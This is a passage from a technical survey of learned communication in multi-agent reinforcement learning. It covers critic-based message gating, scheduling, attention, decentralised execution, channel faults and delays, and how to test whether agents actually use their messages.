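A gate can therefore close too early. Suppose each message carries a penalty of 0.05. With $w = v = 0.1$, sending raises the expected reward by only 0.02, so silence is better. With $w = v = 1$, sending would raise it by 1, twenty times the penalty, but the agents never reach those values if the gate closes first.

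IC3Net treats the gate's decision as an action and trains it with the score-function gradient. According to *When to Communicate* (2026), this makes communication unstable during training. The paper proposes basing the decision on how much the agents' beliefs differ. Farooq and Iqbal train their gate with Gumbel-Softmax, which gives it an approximate gradient. In *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried approximate gradients and a sparsity penalty without success, then turned to supervised learning.

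### Labels from the critic

Their method, Gated-ACML, uses a centralised critic to make the labels:

1. It trains the actors, the message networks and the critic with all gates open.
2. For each observation of agent $i$, it computes the action $a_i^C$ that the agent chooses with communication and the action $a_i^I$ that it chooses without.
3. The critic scores both, with the teammates' actions held fixed:
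$$\Delta Q = Q(\mathbf{o}, a_i^C, a_{-i}^C) - Q(\mathbf{o}, a_i^I, a_{-i}^C).$$
4. The label is "send" if $\Delta Q$ exceeds a threshold $T$, and "don't send" otherwise.
5. The gate learns to predict this label from the agent's own observation. The algorithm trains one agent's gate at a time.

To remove about 70% of messages, the algorithm sorts recent values of $\Delta Q$ and sets $T$ at the 70th percentile. Another version uses a moving average of $\Delta Q$ as the threshold, which adapts to changing conditions but does not hold the share of messages removed constant.

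The following invented values are for a car near a road junction, with $T = 1$.

| Position of the car | Value with messages | Value without | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction | −4 | −12 | 8 | Send |
| Approaching it | 6 | 4 | 2 | Send |
| Past it | 20.3 | 20 | 0.3 | Don't send |

The label depends on the difference between the critic's estimates with and without messages, which can be much smaller than the estimates themselves. If the critic's estimates for the third row are 0.5 too high with messages and 0.4 too low without them, the difference becomes 1.2 and the label changes to "send", although each error is below 3%.

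Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. If each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the label is almost never wrong in the first row, but it is wrong 24% of the time in the second and 31% in the third. The gate can average out these errors because it follows the majority of labels for similar observations. But if the critic makes the same error every time, more data only reinforces the wrong answer.

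Gated-ACML probably overestimates the value of messages consistently. Its actors always receive messages in step 1, so they never learn to act without them. When an actor then receives zeros instead, it may choose a worse action than an agent used to acting without messages would.

The label also measures the wrong benefit for some tasks. It compares two actions of agent $i$, while the gate controls what agent $i$ sends to others. In the speaker-listener task, the speaker cannot move, so $\Delta Q$ would always be zero and a positive threshold would block the only useful messages. This mismatch matters less in traffic, because a car that needs information about others is often one that the others need to know about.

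Mao and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, packet routing and Wi-Fi configuration, and averaged the results over ten runs. With eight cars and the moving threshold, the gate removed 70% of messages and the reward rose from $-103.5$ to $-69.4$. They suggest that messages sent far from the junction had distracted the drivers and made them too cautious. The cars finished sooner with the gate (32 steps instead of 43) but had slightly more collisions (2.1 instead of 1.7), so the improvement depends on how the reward weighs delays against collisions.

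In a routing task with six routers, setting the fixed threshold to remove 24% of messages raised the reward by 14%. Removing 67% lowered the reward by 9%, and removing 87% lowered it by 19%. Removing all messages lowered it by 59%, so the last 13% of messages were especially valuable. The experiment did not include random pruning at the same rates, which would have shown how much the choice of messages mattered.

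On the largest routing task, with 24 routers and 128 paths, none of the methods learned to route packets. The critic could not provide correct labels, and the number of messages became almost random. The same kind of gate let through 20% of messages in one system and 82% in another.

### Labels for a whole group in ATOC

*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) had introduced labels computed by the critic two years earlier, in a method called ATOC. Every 15 steps, each agent's gate determines whether it starts a communication group with a limited number of nearby agents. A recurrent network combines the group members' hidden states and returns a result to each member. The critic then scores every member's action with and without this result, and $\Delta Q$ is the difference averaged over the group. Unlike the label in Gated-ACML, this average includes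 the benefit to the other agents.

At the end of each episode, ATOC rescales the differences so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and it trains the gate to predict these values instead of using a fixed threshold. Differences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but so do differences of $-3$, $-2$ and $-1$, even though communication did harm in all three cases. ATOC also records differences only for groups that formed, so a gate that stays closed in some situation gets no labels there. The critic is local, since it takes one agent's observation and action.

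In the main experiment, 50 agents had to occupy 50 landmarks, and each could see only three other agents and four landmarks. Over 30 test games, ATOC's agents occupied 92% of the landmarks. DDPG, which is ATOC without communication, reached 22%. CommNet, which gives each agent the average of its teammates' hidden states, reached 12%. ATOC's result fell to 40% when Jiang and Lu switched off its messages after training.

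The ATOC paper does not report how many messages the gate removed. Mao and colleagues counted the messages sent in a modified version of ATOC and compared them with a system in which every agent always sends. The modified version sent 37% as many messages with four cars, 64% with eight and 113% with sixteen. In the larger Wi-Fi task it sent 393% as many, because one agent can belong to several groups and send messages in each.

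### Asking the teammates who matter

I2C's gate decides whom to ask instead of when to broadcast. Its labels come from a test of influence, which measures how much a teammate's action changes the agent's own best choice. For agent $i$ and teammate $j$, the test works as follows:

1. The algorithm fixes all the teammates' actions and uses the centralised critic to score each action of agent $i$. It converts the scores to probabilities, with higher-valued actions more likely:
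$$P(a_i \mid a_{-i}, \mathbf{o}) \propto \exp\big(\lambda\, Q(a_i, a_{-i}, \mathbf{o})\big).$$
2. It repeats the calculation without fixing $j$'s action. It converts the values of all combinations of $a_i$ and $a_j$ to probabilities and adds them up over $a_j$.
3. It measures the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:
$$I_i^j = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(a_i \mid a_{-i}, \mathbf{o})\,\|\,P(a_i \mid a_{-ij}, \mathbf{o})\big).$$
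4. The label is "ask" if $I_i^j$ reaches a threshold.
5. A small network learns to predict the label from agent $i$'s own observation and the identity of agent $j$.

Suppose agents $i$ and $j$ can each go to a left or a right landmark. The critic assigns a value of 2 if they choose different landmarks and 0 if they choose the same one, and $\lambda = 1$. If $j$ goes left, $i$ should go right with probability 0.88. Without conditioning on $j$'s action, both directions have probability 0.5. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.33. For a distant teammate whose action doesn't affect the critic's values, the divergence is zero.

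Influence is an imperfect measure of the need for information. If $j$ always goes left in this situation, agent $i$ could learn to expect it, but the divergence would still be 0.33 because step 2 uses the critic's values, not $j$'s policy. The reverse error is also possible, since a speaker that cannot move has no influence through its actions, even if it is the only agent that knows the target.

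Ding and colleagues avoided the second problem in their traffic experiment by measuring the influence of messages instead of actions. They added this test to TarMAC and gave its critic the messages as an additional input. Each car could see only its own grid cell, and an episode succeeded if there were no collisions. On the map with one junction, the gate reduced communication by about 34%, and the success rate was 97.9%, compared with 97.6% for plain TarMAC. On the map with four junctions, it reduced communication by about 37%, and the success rate rose from 89.2% to 92.2%. IC3Net's success rate on this map was only 40.5%, lower than the 48.1% achieved when cars could not communicate.

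Ding and colleagues also compared I2C with agents that asked teammates at random, about equally often, a comparison the Gated-ACML experiments lack. In the landmark task, I2C's agents occupied 6.13 of seven landmarks, while those that asked at random occupied 4.79. The gain therefore came from asking the right teammates at the right time, and not just from fewer messages. Early in an episode, when they were choosing targets, I2C's agents contacted more than 80% of the teammates they could see, but only about 10% at the end.

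### Priority weights for a shared channel

Some channels limit the number of senders directly. If two radios transmit on the same frequency at once, for example, their signals interfere. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed SchedNet for teams in which only $k$ of $n$ agents may broadcast at each step:

1. Each agent computes a message and a priority weight $w_i$ from its own observation.
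2. A scheduler selects the $k$ agents with the highest weights. In another version, it draws them at random, with higher weights more likely.
3. The selected agents broadcast, and every agent chooses an action from its own observation and these messages.
4. A centralised critic estimates $Q(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{w})$, the return given the full state and all the weights. The weight networks follow the pathwise gradient
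$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \mathbf{w}\; \nabla_{\mathbf{w}} Q(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{w})\big].$$
5. The message and action networks train separately with a score-function gradient.

Step 4 treats the weights as continuous actions, as MADDPG does with messages, so the scheduler doesn't need a derivative. But if the scheduler always selects the highest weights, only their order matters. For example, lowering a weight from 0.74 to 0.70 changes nothing if the next highest is 0.27. The true return is then flat with occasional jumps, and the critic has a useful slope only because its network smooths the jumps. Random selection makes the return change gradually with the weights.

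The scheduler has to compare weights from all the agents, but it doesn't have to be a central computer. Kim and colleagues point out that the agents can make the selection among themselves using a protocol like Wi-Fi's, where devices listen before transmitting.

In the predator-prey experiment, four agents searched for a prey, and one agent could see further than the others. Only one agent could broadcast per step. Selecting the agent with the highest weight improved performance, measured by the time to catch the prey, by 43% over taking turns. In one sample of 25 steps, the agent with the wider view broadcast 14 times and the others three or four times each. Teams with no limit on broadcasts did best. Selecting the sender at random according to the weights was only slightly better than taking turns, despite its smoother gradient.

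### Attention does not remove messages

TarMAC's receivers use attention weights to combine their messages. To make these weights possible, each sender adds a signature $k_i$ that describes whom its message may concern. Receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its hidden state and compares it with every signature:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\big(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(q_j \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}\big)},$$

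where $d$ is the length of a signature. If three messages score 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The third message has almost no effect, but its sender has already transmitted it. The receiver needs the signature to calculate the weight, so attention alone doesn't reduce the number of messages sent. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes attention weights, which give degrees of importance, from explicit decisions about which links to use.

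Attention can still improve performance. Das and colleagues tested TarMAC on a traffic task with four junctions and up to 20 cars, averaging five runs. Success was 74.1% without communication, 78.9% with CommNet's averaging and 84.6% with attention. Adding a second round of messages before each action raised it to 97.1% but doubled the number of messages. In a search task, attention made no difference when all four agents looked for the same colour (89.5% with or without it). When they had different goals, it raised success from 82.4% to 85.8%, though the margins of error overlapped.

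Das and colleagues note that attention is also poorly suited to competitive tasks, because every receiver gets at least a little of each message. They therefore combined attention with IC3Net's gate. When ten predators hunted a prey that had a reason not to reveal its location, episodes with the combined method averaged 41.7 steps, compared with 52.4 for IC3Net alone.

### Learned graphs

Another approach learns a graph whose links determine who may send to whom. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024) introduced CommFormer, which searches for a good graph and trains the agents' networks to use it. Because a link is either present or absent, the method replaces it with a continuous quantity during training to obtain a gradient. CommFormer performed about as well as methods in which all agents share information. *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems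 from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024) added a gate that lets each agent decide when to receive messages. Performance stayed about the same in most scenarios.

In a sparse graph, information from outside an agent's neighbourhood may arrive late because other agents have to relay it, as Wittner points out. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes using a fixed graph instead of learning one. In a team of $N$, each agent sends to either one other agent or about $\log_2 N$ others. With 100 agents, the larger limit is seven recipients instead of 99. The experiments give the fixed graph, a random graph and CommFormer the same limits, which separates the effect of which links are chosen from the effect of how many there are.

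### Gates against simpler networks

*Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes three measures of efficiency. The first divides the entropy of the messages by the success rate, and the second divides the similarity between different agents' messages by the success rate. Lower values are better for both. The third divides the success rate by the number of messages, so higher is better.

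The entropy measure is questionable because it treats the components of a single message as probabilities and so measures how evenly they are spread. A sender that chooses equally often among $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and the three other messages with a single 1 can convey two bits per message, but each message has an entropy of zero by this measure. If the sender always transmits $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, it conveys nothing, but each message has an entropy of two bits.

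The paper adds the first two measures to the training loss as penalties on entropy and similarity. It compares five methods on a traffic task with five cars. The last two columns give the success rate per message, in units of $10^{-7}$.

| Method | How agents communicate | Success, usual loss | Success, new loss | Per message, usual loss | Per message, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | Everyone sends, receivers average | 0.72 | 0.99 | 8.79 | 13.47 |
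| IC3Net | A gate for each sender | 0.88 | 1.00 | 12.39 | 14.48 |
| TarMAC | Everyone sends, receivers use attention | 0.79 | 0.95 | 8.14 | 9.88 |
| GA-Comm | Learned links and attention | 0.96 | 0.99 | 12.35 | 12.73 |
| MAGIC | Attention, with all links open in this test | 0.89 | 1.00 | 10.88 | 12.22 |

In this task, IC3Net clearly beat CommNet with the usual loss. With the new loss, CommNet almost caught up, even though it has no gate, and was more efficient than the three methods with attention. Judging by the figures, IC3Net then sent only about 6% fewer messages than CommNet.

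Five cars in one environment are limited evidence, but results from Kapoor and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their plain Transformer, trained with a penalty on bits, often matched or beat specialised designs on larger tasks. Elaborate gates no longer consistently achieve better task performance than simpler networks with a good training objective. These gates are still useful where many messages are redundant, as in Ding and colleagues' traffic experiment. A channel that only one agent can use at a time also still needs a scheduler, because shortening messages does not determine which agent sends next.

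## Running the team after the critic is removed

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the program discards everything used only to update them, including the critic, any mixing network and the replay buffer. Each agent keeps its actor and the network that produces its messages, along with any gate, attention network or memory they need. In the number game, the sender keeps $w$ and the receiver keeps $v$. The agents can no longer use the full state or their teammates' observations, except for what the messages contain.

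Removing the critic doesn't by itself make a team decentralised, because the remaining networks may still need a central computer or a faster communication channel than the agents have.

### A checklist for decentralised execution

Three questions settle most cases:

1. Who combines the messages? A receiver can average or weight the messages that reach it. If a separate device does this, every agent depends on its connection to that device.
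2. How many rounds of messages must fit between an observation and the action that follows? Each round takes time, and a slow radio may not manage even one.
3. Does any network read all the observations? If so, the team is really a single agent that controls several bodies.

CommNet is a borderline case. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, describe it as one large network that maps all the agents' observations to all their actions. Inside this network, each agent $j$ has its own hidden vector $h_j$. In every communication round, a function $f$ computes a new vector from the old one and from $\bar{h}_{-j}$, the average of the other agents' vectors:

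$$h_j \leftarrow f\big(h_j,\, \bar{h}_{-j}\big).$$

CommNet can run on separate agents if they all broadcast their vectors. The function $f$ in its update rule takes only one agent's vector and an average, so each agent can compute its own average and its own action. The agents can repeat the broadcast and update several times within one time step. Simões and colleagues conclude that CommNet can't run on separate agents because it outputs all their actions at once, but the update rule doesn't require this. CommNet can also handle a changing number of agents, because an average works for any number. Sukhbaatar and colleagues list this as an advantage, though Simões and colleagues write that CommNet can't do it.

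The main obstacle is the time agents need to communicate before acting. The basic version of CommNet uses two communication rounds before every action. A recurrent version replaces rounds with time steps, so a vector that an agent broadcasts at one step reaches the others at the next. In a traffic task with one junction, the version with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, had the lowest failure rate, at 1.6%, compared with 2.2% for the basic version. Part of this success came from the LSTM's memory, since even without a communication channel it reduced failures from 20.6% to 9.4%.

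Other tasks do need a round of communication before the agents act. In another of their experiments, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each chose one of five levers, and the team did best if they all chose different ones. Agents using CommNet, trained on reward alone, pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% without communication. The game lasts one step, so if messages arrived a step late, the agents would have to choose before reading any.

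BiCNet, from *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (2017), fails more clearly. According to Simões and colleagues, its policy network takes both an agent's own view and a shared view of all the agents. *Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients*, which introduced COMA, describes BiCNet as a centralised control policy that conditions on the entire state. BiCNet's agents also pass a recurrent state from neighbour to neighbour while they compute their actions. In a chain of ten agents, information needs nine transfers to get from one end to the other, all within one time step.

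A central message coordinator, such as the proxy described earlier, fails on the first question. Each round also takes two transmissions, one to the coordinator and one back. If the messages are raw observations, the coordinator reads them all and the team fails on the third question too. ATOC has a smaller version of this problem because some device must run the recurrent network that combines a group's hidden states.

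| Method | Who combines the messages | Exchanges needed before each action | Network that reads all observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL, MADDPG, A3C2 | The receiver | None, messages arrive for the next step | None |
| CommNet, basic | Each receiver, if all agents broadcast | Two rounds | None, if each agent runs its own part |
| CommNet, recurrent | Each receiver, if all agents broadcast | None, messages arrive for the next step | None, if each agent runs its own part |
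| BiCNet | A recurrent network that runs from agent to agent | A chain through the whole team | The policy |
| Central coordinator | The coordinator | One transmission each way | The coordinator, if the messages are observations |

Labels in the literature don't always follow this checklist. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies CommNet, BiCNet and DIAL as centralised protocols because their messages go to the whole system, although DIAL's agents can run on separate machines that exchange one bit per step.

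### Teams that act in silence

Some teams have no communication channel after training, even if their critics exchanged messages during training. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives security and privacy as reasons for this, for example in drones that should not share their information.

Silence sets a limit that no critic can lift. In the number game, a receiver without messages has to give answers that don't depend on $s$. Whatever answer $a$ it gives, its expected reward is

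$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a-1)^2 + (a+1)^2\big] = -(a^2 + 1),$$

which is at most $-1$. The critics could exchange $s$ perfectly throughout training without changing this. In the same way, a silent listener in the speaker-listener task can do no better than guess among three landmarks. The silent COMA, VDN and QMIX teams that failed all four of Simões and colleagues' tasks probably ran into the same limit.

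Silent teams can still learn conventions. If two robots have to occupy two landmarks that both can see, training can settle that one always goes left and the other always goes right. They can also infer some facts from their own observations, an ability that Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, train directly. In their method, TACO, each agent initially receives a summary $v$ of its teammates' hidden states. A second network learns to reconstruct this summary as $\hat{v}$ from the agent's own history, and the policy uses the mixture

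$$\bar{v} = \alpha \hat{v} + (1-\alpha)\, v.$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so by the end the agents no longer communicate.

Li and colleagues tested TACO on StarCraft battles and simulated football, and report that it came close to or beat methods that kept communicating. They acknowledge that an agent cannot reconstruct the whole state from local observations. Reconstruction was much easier when the summary gave more weight to the most relevant teammates. These teammates are often nearby, so the agent's own history already contains much of the same information.

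In the number game, the history contains nothing useful, so the receiver's best reconstruction is always 0 and the mixture is $(1-\alpha)ws$. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, the receiver can compensate by increasing $v$. With $w = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, $v = 10$ still earns the maximum reward. At $\alpha = 1$ the message disappears and the reward drops to $-1$. Good results late in training therefore don't guarantee that the team can work without its channel. TACO's reconstruction loss also trains the network that produces the summaries, which makes them easier to reconstruct. In the number game, this would push $w$ towards zero, because a constant message is the easiest to predict.

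Agents without a channel can also signal through their movements. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) trained pursuers to catch an evader and measured the information they shared through behaviour alone. They shared up to 0.375 bits per step on average, compared with at most 0.15 under other training methods. Identifying one of three colours takes 1.58 bits, which would require at least five steps at that rate, even if the movements conveyed nothing else. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) builds a protocol on this idea, in which agents encode messages in scouting actions that everyone observes and teammates decode them with a shared mapping. These actions are effectively a channel, and an agent cannot take a regular action in a step it uses to signal. The protocol also requires a sender that can act visibly, which the immobile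 speaker in the speaker-listener task cannot do.

### A protocol fitted to its channel

A team that keeps its channel needs it to behave as it did in training. Suppose the number game's agents learned $w = v = 1$ on a perfect channel, but the channel in deployment halves every message. The receiver then answers $0.5s$ and the team earns $-0.25$. The gradient would have corrected this error during training by increasing $w$ or $v$, but nothing corrects it afterwards.

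Noise also changes which receiver is best. If the sender keeps $w = 1$ and the channel adds noise with variance 0.5, the expected reward is

$$-(v - 1)^2 - 0.5\,v^2.$$

A receiver that learned $v = 1$ without noise earns $-0.5$. One trained with the noise would learn $v = 2/3$ and earn $-0.33$, because responding less to the message also means responding less to the noise.

Simões and colleagues tested A3C2 with three kinds of fault on all four of their tasks:

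- The channel lost half the messages, and receivers got zeros instead.
- It added normal noise with variance 0.5 to messages whose components lie between $-1$ and 1.
- With probability 0.5, messages overlapped, and receivers got a sum or average instead of separate messages.

Lost messages did the most damage, while the agents could often compensate for noise or overlap by learning a more robust code. Even with all three faults at once, the teams beat those without communication. Lost messages also do more damage than noise in the number game. If half the messages disappear, the receiver can do no better than answer 0 each time, so the team earns $-0.5$ on average, compared with $-0.33$ for noise.

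Because the faults were present throughout training, the results show that agents can learn a code for a faulty channel, but they don't test how well a code learned on a clean channel would work on a faulty one. In Ahilan and Dayan's experiment with dropped messages, listeners trained on a perfect channel were much less robust.

The learned protocol also depends on communication range and team size. In Simões and colleagues' traffic task, a car's message reaches only the cars at the same intersection, so the learned code doesn't need to distinguish between intersections. If an A3C2 actor has a separate input for each teammate, it can treat a missing teammate as a lost message, but it has no input for an additional one. CommNet averages the messages it receives, so it can accept any number of senders.

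### Late messages

Simões and colleagues counted delayed messages as lost, but a late message can do more harm than a lost one. Suppose $s$ now changes over time, flipping its sign with probability 0.1 at each step, and the receiver has to answer with the current value. A message that is $d$ steps old has a correlation of $0.8^d$ with the current value. If the receiver simply repeats the message, the expected reward is

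$$-2(1 - 0.8^d).$$

This is $-0.4$ after one step and $-1.34$ after five, which is worse than the $-1$ earned when no message is sent. A receiver with access to the message's age should multiply a five-step-old message by $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, which earns $-0.89$.

Wittner describes delay as a less studied problem and cites a method for fixed delays, in which a recurrent network accumulates several late messages. Gao and colleagues deal with random delays of one to five steps that the agents cannot observe. Their method, CDCMA, uses a critic during training to score each late message in two ways. The gain is the difference between the critic's estimates with the message and without it. The delay cost measures how much the agent's preferred actions would differ if the message were up to date:

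$$c = \big[Q(m_{\text{late}}) - Q(\varnothing)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{\pi}(m_{\text{now}})\,\|\,\tilde{\pi}(m_{\text{late}})\big).$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for no message, $\tilde{\pi}$ turns the critic's values into action probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost.

After training, the agents use the result as follows:

1. A small network predicts $c$ for each teammate from the agent's own observation and the messages it already has. The agent requests a message only if the prediction is positive.
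2. The sender predicts its own next few observations and includes them in the message, so that part of the message is still current when it arrives.
3. The receiver weights the messages by their content, as in TarMAC, and also by the score it predicted when it made the request.

Gao and colleagues compared CDCMA with seven other methods on two particle tasks and two StarCraft maps, using four seeds. They defined four delay distributions of increasing difficulty. The table shows results for CDCMA and the best of the other methods under the easiest and hardest distributions.

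| Task | CDCMA, easiest | Best other, easiest | CDCMA, hardest | Best other, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation (reward) | −1.70 | −2.08 | −1.89 | −2.53 |
| Predator-prey (reward) | −0.93 | −1.10 | −0.97 | −1.66 |
| StarCraft 1o_2r_vs_4r (wins) | 87.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 49.2% |
| StarCraft 1o_10b_vs_1r (wins) | 92.2% | 66.4% | 73.4% | 44.5% |

CDCMA had the best average in every case, but longer delays still reduced its performance by about 19 to 24 percentage points on the StarCraft maps. The comparison somewhat favours CDCMA because most of the other methods assume that messages arrive immediately. DACOM, one of the two designed for delays, ran without the component that decides how long to wait for messages.

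When Gao and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance fell most without the predicted observations. Predicting as far ahead as the longest delay worked best. Predicting further ahead worked less well, which is consistent with prediction errors accumulating.

They also trained agents on the easiest distribution and tested them on the hardest without further training. In cooperative navigation, CDCMA scored $-1.93$, almost the same as the $-1.89$ of agents trained on the hardest distribution. This is encouraging for a protocol that is fixed after training, but the test changed how often long delays occurred and kept the same five-step maximum as training. The experiments also assumed that no messages were lost and that requests arrived instantly, which is hard to reconcile with replies that take up to five steps.

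### Partners that trained separately

A working protocol is only useful to agents that share it. In the number game, a sender with $w = 1$ and a receiver with $v = -1$ each earn the maximum of 0 with their own partners. Together they produce the answer $-s$ and earn

$$-(-s - s)^2 = -4,$$

compared with $-1$ for silence. If teams are equally likely to learn either code, mixed pairs earn $-2$ on average.

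Mismatched symbols can be less harmful. If two teams each learn one of the six codes for three colours at random, a pair with one agent from each team agrees on all three colours with probability 1/6, on exactly one with probability 1/2, and on none with probability 1/3. On average they agree on one colour in three, the same as they would by guessing.

Such mismatches do arise in practice. Simões and colleagues observed opposite traffic codes in two separately trained teams, but they didn't mix cars from the two teams, so the number of collisions this would cause is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Chauhan and Bera's robot arms, where a learned sender did much better when it started with a receiver that already understood a hand-written code. But that sender could still adapt, which a team in the field normally can't.

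A short period of joint training is one possible remedy, but it can fail, as the number game shows. If the mismatched sender and receiver both follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, $w$ falls from 1 to 0.6 and $v$ rises from $-1$ to $-0.6$. Both then continue towards zero, the saddle point where learning stops, so the agents lose two good codes and stop communicating. If only the receiver learns, $v$ becomes positive after four steps and approaches 1. When agents are newly paired, only one should therefore learn at a time, adapting to the other's established code.

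A receiver trained with many different senders also needs some way to find out which code its current partner uses, for example from the results of earlier exchanges. Otherwise, if half of the senders use $w = 1$ and half use $w = -1$, the best single value is $v = 0$, as with old messages in a replay buffer.

Wittner reports that agents whose communication is grounded in a shared external language can interact with newly added agents, and even with people, without further training. This grounding requires an extra supervised signal for the messages.

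### Training without a central critic

Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) object to the centralised critic itself in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*. They point out that robots in rough terrain may only have short-range radio, so they can't send all their data to one place for training. They also argue that policies trained with global information may fail when they have to act without it. The first objection matters mainly for training in the field, because a simulator already has the full state.

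Their algorithm, DG-MAPPO, replaces the central critic with messages between neighbours:

1. Each agent sends a vector to its neighbours and combines the vectors it receives, using attention weights. The agents repeat this for $K$ rounds, or hops, so information can travel up to $K$ links.
2. Each agent adds the result to its own observation. Its actor and its own critic both use this combined input.
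3. The agents learn from a team reward. If they only receive individual rewards, they can average them by exchanging messages.
4. Each agent updates its own actor and critic, and then averages the parameters of its attention network with those of its neighbours. An additional loss penalises differences between neighbours' final vectors.

The averaging in step 4 keeps neighbours' networks similar from the start. It would not fix agents that already had opposite codes, since the average of $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ is zero.

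Shaik and colleagues compared DG-MAPPO with three methods that use central information during training. DG-MAPPO had the best or joint best win rate on nine of ten StarCraft maps. The table shows the percentage win rates on five of these maps.

| Map | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 88.2 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 88.7 |
| 25m | 100.0 | 95.0 | 86.9 | 95.3 |
| MMM2 | 81.8 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 98.9 |
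| 6h_vs_8z | 88.4 | 76.2 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.3 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 91.9 |

These results don't show that local critics train better than central ones. DG-MAPPO's agents communicate during battles and the other teams' agents don't, so communication alone could explain the difference. Shaik and colleagues also took the other methods' StarCraft scores from earlier publications. Some leads are also small. On 6h_vs_8z, DG-MAPPO won 95.0% of battles and MAT-Dec 93.8%, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either score (2.7 and 4.7 points). A fair test would give both teams the same communication channel and change only the critic.

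DG-MAPPO passes two questions on the checklist, because each receiver combines its own messages and no network reads all the raw observations. The difficulty is the number of communication rounds, since the standard design uses one hop per agent and a team of 25 would need 25 exchanges before every action. Fewer hops may be enough. On MMM2 with a shorter communication range, ten agents won 93.1% of battles with ten hops and 90.6% with one. If each agent had five neighbours and sent vectors of 128 numbers, the team would send 64,000 numbers per time step with ten hops and 6,400 with one.

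Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that central training needs less communication when every agent can reach the central computer directly. They argue that their method scales better when data has to travel through a chain of agents, where the cost of central training grows with the square of the team size $N$. But their own formula for DG-MAPPO's messages is

$$K \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\mathcal{N}_i|\,|h|,$$

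where $|\mathcal{N}_i|$ is the number of neighbours and $|h|$ the length of a vector. With $K = N/2$, the value in their comparison, and a fixed number of neighbours, this also grows with $N^2$. The advantage in scaling requires a number of hops that doesn't grow with the team.

*Dreamer-CPC* blocks all gradients between agents. Each agent trains its message network to help its own world model predict its observations, so the sender needs no reward. With MADDPG, the critic of a sender that never receives a reward would estimate zero for every message, so the sender would learn nothing.

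The paper tests this in two tasks where only the receiver earns rewards. In Observer, the sender sees which of 16 cells contains a reward, and the receiver has to go there and dig. In CatchApple, the sender watches an object fall and the receiver has to be in the right column when it lands. The object is hidden for part of its fall, so the sender has to remember its path. The table gives the average return over the middle half of ten runs. IPPO-CPC also learns messages without reward, but only from the current observation.

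| Method | Observer | CatchApple |
|---|---|---|
| Shared observations | 53.63 | 38.21 |
| Dreamer-CPC, four symbols with 5 options each | 39.85 | 28.53 |
| Dreamer-CPC, one symbol with 20 options | 19.72 | 20.47 |
| IPPO-CPC, better of the same two formats | 7.31 | 5.52 |
| Dreamer agents without communication | 0.48 | 5.93 |

Dreamer-CPC reached about three quarters of the return of agents that shared their observations directly. A single symbol with 20 options could identify all 16 cells in Observer, but the agents did only half as well with it as with four smaller symbols. They apparently had difficulty learning the code, since the channel had enough capacity.

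Learning without the receiver's reward also means that the sender gets no training signal about which of its observations the receiver needs. This hardly matters in either task, because the sender observes little except the useful fact. A sender with many irrelevant observations and a narrow channel might transmit the wrong ones, whereas a gradient from the receiver or a centralised critic would push it towards sending the useful ones. The experiments involve only two agents and include no method with a centralised critic, so they don't show how much return the agents lose by training separately.

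## Testing whether messages are used and what they mean

A team that scores higher with a channel than without one may still not be communicating. The channel adds parameters to the networks, and training it often adds another loss. Either can improve a receiver that ignores its messages. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents with MAPPO and also taught them to describe their observations in a small hand-designed language. In a predator-prey game, agents that learned the language but had no channel did better than agents with neither. Anyone who compared only the full system with the agents that had neither would have credited that gain to the messages.

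Agents can also coordinate through behaviour that others see. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples and clean a river. The agent moved only when it was heading for an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view. If such a team also had a message channel, its reward wouldn't show whether the information came from messages or from movement.

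### A test procedure

Four steps, in order, separate these explanations:

1. Train another team from scratch without a channel and compare the rewards. A further control keeps the channel but delivers random messages throughout training, so the networks have the same size.
2. Take the finished team and change only its messages. Silence the channel, shuffle the messages between episodes, or replace them with a chosen message.
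3. Measure whether the messages depend on what the sender observed or is about to do. This is positive signalling.
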